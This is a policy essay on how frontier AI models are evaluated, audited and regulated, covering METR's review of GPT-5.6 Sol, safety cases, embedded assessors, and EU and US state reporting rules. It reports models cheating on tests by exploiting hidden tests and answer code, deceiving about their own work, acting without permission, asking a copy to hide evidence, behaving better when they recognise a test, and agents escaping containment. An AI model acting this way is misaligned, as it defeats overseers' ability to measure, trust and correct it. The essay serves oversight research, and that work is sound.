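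For all these tests, the reviewer needs to see the model's full written reasoning, which helps distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is deliberately underperforming. METR had this access for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewer also needs the developer's own results, to check whether they conflict with the reviewer's. A developer may provide only an assurance that they don't. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones.

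In behaviour tests, evaluators put the model in situations where it could deceive a user, exceed its instructions or evade oversight, and record how often it does. Such tests can lead a company to change its plans, as when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal testing. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. To check a finding like this, an outsider needs records of what the model has done in ordinary internal use as well as in staged tests, and the developer decides which of these records to show.

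To test safeguards, evaluators turn the refusals and filters back on and try to get harmful help anyway. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and its US counterpart CAISI several versions of their filters, along with details of the filters' design, their known weaknesses and the scores they gave. A tester without this information can still attack the model, but has to guess where the weak points are. Developers can withhold the thresholds at which filters act, the data used to train them and the rules on which employees may use an unfiltered model.

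While a model is still inside the company, the safeguards to test are isolation and monitoring. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes the company's own tests of both. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should not be able to reach. To verify the results, an outsider would need access to the company's network, or at least to the logs.

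The evaluators then compare the results with a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model that has it needs adequate safeguards before deployment. "Critical" capability could open up new routes, and requires safeguards during development as well. These thresholds are defined in words, so somebody has to decide which test results count as crossing them. AISI aims to decide this in advance for each threshold, because otherwise a developer can look at the scores first and then decide what they mean. The reviewer also needs to see the reasoning that connects a score to a real harm, and a baseline such as the performance of human experts.

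OpenAI has since proposed basing limits on a number, perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the N words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. A limit set in perplexity would miss much of the same progress that a limit set in training compute misses.

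The written decision comes last. An outside tester can publish a view, but the terms of access may limit what the tester can say. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions and that both sides understood it to be about confidentiality. But METR added that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

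### How scoring decides whether GPT-5.6 Sol passes

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR's method fits a curve to the results:

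P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the time horizon. If a model usually succeeds even on the longest tasks, h lies beyond the range of the data, and a few results on long tasks can move it a long way.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

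METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The table's last column compares each estimate with an illustrative rule under which a model fails if its horizon is 40 hours or more.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Pass |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fail |
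| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Fail |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, as Anthropic estimated in June 2026, the choice of scoring rule can change the estimate by as much as about 18 months of progress would. Even under the standard method, the top of the confidence interval is exactly at the 40-hour threshold, so a regulator who required the whole interval to fall below the threshold would not pass the model.

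None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as success credits the model with programming work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

The best choice may also depend on the danger being tested for. A regulator concerned about automated AI research has little reason to credit a model for stealing the answer, but for one concerned about hacking, finding hidden code in a restricted environment is close to the ability being tested. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester could shift the result without changing the model.

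METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. This was sensible, but because METR's own test had failed, its conclusion depended partly on the developer's evidence.

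### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a model look safer than it is, because the model may behave better during the test than afterwards.

OpenAI and Apollo Research published the best-known experiment on this, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, in September 2025. Apollo studies scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The researchers trained models to reason about a written set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming on a test. They then ran 26 evaluations that differed substantially from the training tasks and covered more than 180 environments. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

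The researchers could not rule out that part of this apparent thirtyfold improvement came from the models recognising tests. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in an alignment test. When the researchers altered this reasoning to make a model more or less aware of being tested, it acted covertly less often the more aware it was. This is strong evidence that awareness affects behaviour, but the experiment did not measure how often o3 would act covertly in real use.

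More recent findings are similar but less exact. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment, but did not report how often it occurred. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions further joint work with OpenAI that found models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what users ask for as reinforcement learning continues.

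METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because it showed that OpenAI could detect such behaviour and was willing to report it. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. If METR is right, a better score on a behaviour test can be a worse sign, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether it is. METR thinks that finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Examining the model's internal activity may also help reveal deliberate underperformance, but this would need something like AL3 access.

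### Safety cases

One response to weak tests is to ask for a safety case instead of a single score. The idea comes from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using safety cases in decisions about developing and deploying AI, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

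A safety case breaks a general claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Apollo Research's current work at OpenAI shows how this might look. It will assess four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or the controls on it:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
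4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The second claim depends on the model not recognising the tests. The third depends heavily on the fourth, because a clean record is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed an attempt.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. The company is still working on a framework to codify the practice. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so internal and external deployment need separate arguments.

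Before a run starts or continues, the developer should have evidence on the following points:

- **The training tasks.** Staff and AI agents have checked the data and repaired faulty tasks that would reward cheating. The grading penalises attempts to exploit the environment.
- **The model's behaviour.** The developer has run alignment tests and worst-case stress tests. It has also measured how often the model recognises a test, with a level above which the run may not proceed.
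- **Its written reasoning.** Automated graders can't see the reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its intentions.
- **Containment.** Red teams have attacked the sandboxes and every service the model can reach, including stores of downloaded internet material. They use saved copies of the models in training for this, after a safety analysis.
- **Monitoring and records.** Monitors catch the known kinds of misconduct, and the developer stores transcripts where nobody can alter them. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

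Several of these points respond to the Hugging Face incident, in which agents communicated through a shared software store and staff let a test continue after an alert. Automatic pausing is probably the most useful change, because it does not depend on the person on call understanding the alert.

The journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the guidelines also require a team member who did not write the safety case to look for flaws in it and write a dissent, to which the training team must reply. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The company should have a plan for pausing every affected run if new information, such as a security flaw, undermines the case. After a serious incident, it should publish its conclusions.

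OpenAI had already taken a similar step in August, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). By November it required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment.

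Mowshowitz thinks the list would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, and would count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if something prevented it. A more basic limitation is that everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The guidelines call for auditors to have enough access to check the argument, but no outsider can stop the run, so this is a company check that could supply the evidence for a checkpoint.

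### Assessors inside the company

Someone independent still has to check whether a safety case is true. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announces agreements with four organisations to do some of this checking from inside the company. Six people from Apollo Research will work there for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating. METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models.

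On paper, OpenAI's agreement with four firms offers assessors much more than testers usually get. The resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though each assessor gets only what it and OpenAI agree its work needs. Assessors can also observe training as it happens. The four-month period is several times as long as the 20 business days in the EU Code.

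Outside assessors also face significant restrictions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it had proposed. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside investigators access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, and in October METR wrote that they would ideally have this access.

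Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks conversations with staff matter because they help outsiders learn what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

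Apollo Research's publication terms are better than those METR had in June. The terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), let OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential material but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers will at least know where evidence is missing.

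### Whether such tests can support a legal gate

A law that stops a model because of test results this uncertain may look arbitrary. UK AISI, which runs such tests, thought the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a developer might challenge a failed test in court. If its model failed under one scoring rule, the developer could point to another, equally defensible rule under which the model passed. A regulator that relied on a pass could also let through a dangerous model.

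A regulator can allow for ordinary statistical error with a safety margin, acting well below the level it considers dangerous, as it would have to do anyway to allow for progress between reviews. But a margin does not work for a dispute as large as the one over GPT-5.6 Sol. Covering the 24-fold difference between scoring rules would reduce a 40-hour threshold to about 1.7 hours. That threshold would have stopped another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR had earlier judged a low-risk improvement, with an estimated time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes.

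Tests can clear a model that is far below the danger level. In the earlier result, the top of METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 350 minutes, just under six hours, which is well below a 40-hour threshold. Tests are much less reliable for a model near the danger level, where the decision matters most.

Repeating the tests reduces random error. The average of n independent results has a random error 1/√n as large as that of a single result, so ten repetitions cut it by about two thirds. But repetition does not reduce an error common to every test. A faulty scoring rule will affect all ten results, and a model that recognises the first test will probably recognise the tenth. Repeated tests are more useful when different organisations run them with different methods.

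Regulators can use evidence beyond tests, such as the trend across earlier models, incidents during internal use, and the results of attacks on the safeguards. METR used such evidence to reach its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, and a safety case is a way of organising it. Using this evidence makes the decision less dependent on one number but more dependent on access, because most of the evidence belongs to the developer.

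Monitoring after release can catch what the tests missed, and a regulator could allow a release on condition that monitoring continues. But OpenAI estimates that its expanded internal monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computation needed to run the models it covers. Monitoring also comes too late for irreversible harm, and is of little use once a company has published a model's weights.

Given these replies, the objection does not rule out a legal gate, but the law must decide whether the regulator or the developer bears the burden of proof. If the regulator must prove that a model is dangerous, GPT-5.6 Sol goes ahead, because none of METR's figures was robust enough to serve as proof. If the developer must show that the model is safe, the same uncertainty holds it back, even though METR judged it not significantly beyond the state of the art. The second rule would sometimes delay acceptable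 models, but it would also give developers a reason to grant the access, time and records that could settle the question. Under the first rule, a developer benefits from keeping the reviewer uncertain.

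## Checkpoints that require a report or an audit

Under the frontier AI laws of the European Union and the US states, the question of who bears the burden of proof mostly does not arise, because developers can release a model without waiting for an official's decision. The developer assesses its own model, records its findings, and publishes them or sends them to a regulator. The regulator can act afterwards if the document is missing, false or, in Europe, unconvincing. How much such a checkpoint achieves depends on when the document is due, what it has to contain and what consequences the developer faces for a poor one.

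### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that has used more than 10^25 operations in training counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider, the developer that puts it on the EU market, shows otherwise. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model reaches that amount, or after the provider learns that it will, so notice of a planned run can be due before training starts. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for laboratory staff, that the Act's safety requirements then apply unless the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, grants a waiver.

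The Act's requirements are broad. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, gives the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, so it has to show by other means that it complies. According to Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, companies that have not signed may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

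AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) expected the Code to push companies towards safer practices. The Code relies on two documents. The Safety and Security Framework contains the company's standing rules, including how it assesses risks, which risks it will accept and when it will test. The Model Report applies those rules to one model.

The Framework must also name the trigger points for tests during development. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), treats evaluation as integral to the whole life of a model. The law firm Kennedys describes the tests at these points as lighter than the full assessment; they can be automated, for example. A company can define its trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, compute at the time of use, or the tools the model can reach. These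 options cover nearly every kind of trigger that companies have tried, but the company chooses among them and only has to justify its choice.

The Code does not require the company to send the AI Office the results of these lighter tests as they come in. An official can read in the Framework that a test was due halfway through training, but may not see the result until the model is finished. The tests could still be valuable, since they may lead the company to change course, but during training they are closer to an internal check than to an outside review.

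A company must finalize its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must also reassess the Framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is no longer adequate.

The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the company describes the model, explains why it considers the risks acceptable, and documents its tests and safeguards. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see some of the model's behaviour as well as its scores. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can submit an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to finish the full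 one. A company generally has to update the reports for its most capable models every six months.

The Code also requires outside evaluators, unless a company's model is similar to one already judged safe enough or the company cannot find suitable experts. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the requirement was heavily disputed. Industry argued that it went beyond the Act, which allows internal evaluation. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not assess their own work. The second exception could weaken the requirement considerably, since few organisations can test a frontier model and those few are busy.

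Signatories promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This resembles a hold point, except that the company makes the judgement and the AI Office doesn't have to agree before release.

The Commission can respond afterwards. The rules for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No state law covered here gives a regulator comparable powers over a model.

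However, these powers mainly concern models on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it sells them. OpenAI never planned to release the model that drove the attack on Hugging Face, so the AI Office might have had no Model Report on it.

### Three similar state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 use the same thresholds. The law firm Latham & Watkins' comparison of the three laws, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), finds their core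 duties so similar that a company ready to comply with California's law needs only modest changes to comply with the others.

Outsiders can't easily tell whom these thresholds cover, because developers seldom publish how much compute they used in training. Public lists of models above a threshold are therefore likely to miss some. CSIS relied on public estimates by the research group Epoch AI and concluded that SB 53 would reach only OpenAI and xAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Kodama and Chen also name Google and Anthropic among the companies that California and EU law govern. In Europe, where the threshold is ten times lower, the drafters of the Code's safety chapter wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers.

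All three states require a transparency report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a smaller developer to report only its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outsiders took part, and the other steps it took under its own framework. It can include all this in the "system card" that companies already publish with a new model.

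The transparency report is due no later than deployment, which in the Illinois law means making the model available to a third party for use. Giving outside researchers access for evaluation doesn't count, and neither does using the model inside the company. A developer can therefore train and test a model, and use it on its own code for months, without having to produce a report.

Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework describing how they assess catastrophic risk, when they apply safeguards and how they protect the model's weights. Under SB 53, a developer must comply with its own framework or face a fine. Turning company promises into legal duties is probably the law's most important effect. It also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because precise promises are much easier to break.

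A developer can change its rules, but Illinois requires it to publish any material change, and the reason for it, within 30 days of making it. This partly addresses Stelling and colleagues' earlier criticism that companies had weakened their policies without clear justification. However, the developer can still put the change into effect before explaining it.

California and Illinois require developers to submit a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to the state's emergency management agency in Illinois. These summaries are the only regular state reports that do not depend on a release. They give the regulator a summary of an assessment that the company designed and carried out, rather than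 the underlying evidence.

Law firms disagree about when some duties under the Illinois Act begin. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says transparency reporting starts on 1 January 2028, while Wilson Sonsini (2026) says most duties begin a year earlier. The Act applies the 2028 date only to the framework and the audit, which favours the earlier reading. But a large developer's transparency report must summarise assessments made under that framework, and the Act does not require the framework until 2028. A company might reasonably publish a limited report in 2027 and argue that the rest is not yet due.

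### When an incident makes a report due

Each regime also requires reports of serious incidents, with deadlines that differ a good deal:

| Regime | Deadline |
|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is such a risk |
| Illinois | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is such a risk |
| EU Code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

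The EU also requires progress reports at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. These must explain the root cause and the chain of events. An initial Illinois report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. Illinois recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are tampering with or theft of model weights, and loss of control of a model, if they result in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This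 counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

As far as is known, the Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it would probably count only as deception under this wording. OpenAI could argue that its agents broke rules without deceiving anyone. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the attack much better, but the EU rules might not have covered an unreleased model. Neither definition clearly covers the earlier warning signs, such as the forbidden internet access in May, when a report would have been most useful.

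### The Illinois audit

Developers write all these reports themselves, which is the reports' main weakness. SB 315 is the first US state law to require a check by someone else. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

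The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. In the audit report, the auditor must state whether the company substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the rules. The auditor must also disclose its methods, the kind of information it saw and any conflicts of interest.

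Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Even when officials ask for access to the report, the developer may make the redactions the Act permits. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. This arrangement is unusual because a private auditor chosen and paid by the developer may know more about the developer's safety than the state does.

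The audit checks compliance, so the auditor does not have to test any model. The auditor would catch a company that skipped its own tests or misreported them, but the audit does not establish whether the tests were good, which is the harder question about frontier models. For example, if a company's framework promises an expert review whenever a model passes a certain biology test, and the company carries out every such review, it can pass the audit even if the test is too easy to identify a dangerous model or the threshold is too high.

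The Act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. It requires the developer to retain an auditor annually from January 2028, but the 30-day period begins only when the report arrives, so the public may see nothing until well into 2028.

Earlier bills suggest that even this much was difficult to pass. CSIS found that the first version of RAISE required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement amid fierce opposition. California legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill passed. A Michigan bill still contains one but is not close to approval.

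### Who may act as an auditor

In Illinois, an auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first. Accountants and compliance consultants may not know enough about AI, while safety researchers may have no experience of formal auditing or may be too close to the companies. Latham & Watkins advises developers to start looking for auditors now.

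Two California bills from 2025 would give the state a role in the choice of auditor. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and let people report misconduct. Enrolled auditors would also have to meet standards of conduct. The bill did not itself require frontier developers to undergo audits, so it would apply only when an audit took place for some other reason. Enrolment would make it easier to find out who an auditor was and whether others had complained, but an unqualified firm could still produce a poor audit.

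SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies, often called independent verification organisations, to set safety standards and certify the developers or models that met them. A developer would apply voluntarily, provide whatever evidence the body required, and in return gain some protection in lawsuits if its model later caused harm. The state would supervise the verifiers and could withdraw approval from bad ones, which would require far fewer technical staff than testing every model itself.

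The reward would give companies a reason to cooperate with a reviewer beyond avoiding a fine. But developers could choose their verifier, and one with looser requirements might attract more clients. If its certificate also protected the developer in court, injured people would bear part of the losses from its mistakes. The scheme would rely heavily on the state noticing a lenient verifier before a model it had certified caused harm. In July 2026, a year after these debates, Latham & Watkins still listed California as requiring no independent audit.

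### The White House accord

At the federal level, the Trump administration has asked companies to accept audits but has not made them a legal duty. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Companies are to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an external auditor or evaluator check it again, and make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed.

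On 3 December, the administration and the companies set dates for some of these steps, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing controls, including some to keep models out of systems they should not reach. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

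This is considerably faster than Illinois, which requires no auditor until 2028. It also covers monitoring during training, which the state laws hardly touch, and addresses models entering other systems, which is what went wrong in the summer of 2026. But Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies are to develop standards together at regular meetings, so they will largely decide what their own auditors measure.

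The auditor's findings go to the board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement, and a company that misses a date or hires a weak auditor faces no penalty under it. Embarrassment may still deter companies that signed in public alongside the president. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### One model's calendar

The combined effect is easier to see with an imaginary model, Heron. Its developer is based in California, does business in New York and Illinois, earns $20 billion a year, and has signed both the EU Code and the accord. The company already sells other frontier models. On 1 February 2027 it approves a 90-day pretraining run of 2 × 10^26 operations, to begin on 1 March. Staff start using Heron on 1 July, and the company releases it in the EU and the United States on 14 September.

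The table assumes that the run uses computation at a steady rate, that quarterly summaries follow calendar quarters, and that the first Illinois audit takes six months. It does not account for public holidays.

| Date | What happens or falls due | Source of the duty | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Internal team formed and external auditor hired | White House accord | Calendar |
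| 1 January 2027 | RAISE takes effect; disclosure statement due in Illinois | New York, Illinois | Calendar |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards; first board committee meeting | White House accord | Calendar |
| 15 February 2027 | Notice that Heron will pass 10^25 operations | EU AI Act | Planned training |
| March to May 2027 | Lighter evaluations at points the company has chosen | EU Code | Training |
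| 31 March and 30 June 2027 | Summaries of risk from internal use of earlier models | California, Illinois | Calendar |
| 17 August 2027 | Latest start for 20 business days of outside testing | EU Code | Planned release |
| 14 September 2027 | Model Report to the AI Office; transparency reports published | EU Code, California, New York, Illinois | Release |
| 30 September 2027 | First summary likely to cover internal use of Heron | California, Illinois | Calendar |
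| 1 January 2028 | Illinois framework due; annual audit duty begins | Illinois | Calendar |
| 14 March 2028 | Updated Model Report, if Heron is still among the company's most capable models | EU Code | Six months after release |
| 30 July 2028 | Summary and redacted audit report published | Illinois | 30 days after the report arrives |
| 14 September 2028 | Framework reassessed, if it has not been already | EU Code | A year after release |

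The EU notice is the only document specifically about Heron that a government must receive before September. The company could argue that it did not know the model would pass 10^25 operations until it did. But the run uses that amount in four and a half days, so the notice would still be due by 19 March at the latest, with four fifths of the run left. Heron passes the 10^26 threshold in the state laws on 14 April, halfway through the run, but no state requires a report that day.

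The AI Office does not have to receive Heron's test results until 211 days after the February notice. Outside evaluators may see the model four weeks before release, but they work for the company. The AI Office could ask for information sooner if the notice raised concerns, but the calendar does not require it to.

The quarterly summaries were meant to cover internal use, but Heron's first summary arrives 16 days after the public release and 91 days after staff began using the model. If the release were three weeks later, the summary would come first. The order depends on when the quarter ends, which is a poor way to determine when a regulator learns about a period in which the model might sabotage research or attack another company. If the company kept Heron for its own use, it would never have to produce a Model Report or a transparency report, and a regulator would learn about the model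 mainly through the summaries and the Illinois audit.

Penalties for failing to comply also vary widely. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the largest EU fine would be $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations. The Illinois disclosure statement is the closest thing to a licence, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without one. It consists of details such as addresses, owners and contacts. An earlier version of the Illinois bill set the penalty for failing to file it at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

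### Reports without approval

The best argument for requiring reports without approval is speed. In Heron's calendar, the company never has to wait for a regulator. It can write its Model Report while testing continues, outside testers can work during the final month of preparation, and the audit happens long after the launch. If the model could help defend computer networks or speed up medical research, users get those benefits as soon as the company is ready to launch.

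Requiring reports also spares the state from giving a verdict it may not be able to justify. An official with a veto would have had to choose among METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under a reporting law, the developer can publish all three for other experts to debate. Companies also usually release a model nationwide, so with a state veto, one cautious or politically motivated official in Illinois could delay it for everyone.

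The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a related argument in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It considers mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A company can update its own framework as AI changes, and the law then holds the company to it. There is also a practical case, since a weak duty may do more good than a strong one that never becomes law. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, including SB 1047 with its power to shut a model down, while modest laws close to existing company practice passed.

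These points are fairly convincing for a model the company hosts itself. If the Model Report shows a serious problem, the Commission can demand changes or a recall, and the company can switch the model off. The points are much less convincing if the harm comes before the report, as it can during training and internal use, or if the company has published the weights.

The other weakness is that officials don't have to respond, so a company can send a summary every quarter for years without a reply. The Illinois law requires the emergency management agency and the attorney general to review reports of critical safety incidents, and from 2029 the agency must publish an annual account of them. The law doesn't similarly require anyone to review the quarterly summaries or the audit reports, or to tell a developer that its assessment is inadequate. A company that hears nothing can't tell whether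 officials were satisfied or nobody with the right expertise read its submission, and it may reasonably put less effort into the next one.

Defenders of reporting can reply that people other than officials also read the reports. Researchers, journalists, investors and rival companies can find mistakes in a published report. Employees who know it is false can go to the authorities, with legal protection under the California and Illinois laws, and a false statement can lead to a fine. But this works only for what the public can see. Illinois exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and unredacted audits from its freedom of information law, and tells officials to restrict internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. There are good security reasons for these restrictions, since a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could help an attacker. But they also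 mean that the most sensitive documents have the fewest readers, and that an official who ignores one is unlikely to hear about it from anyone else.

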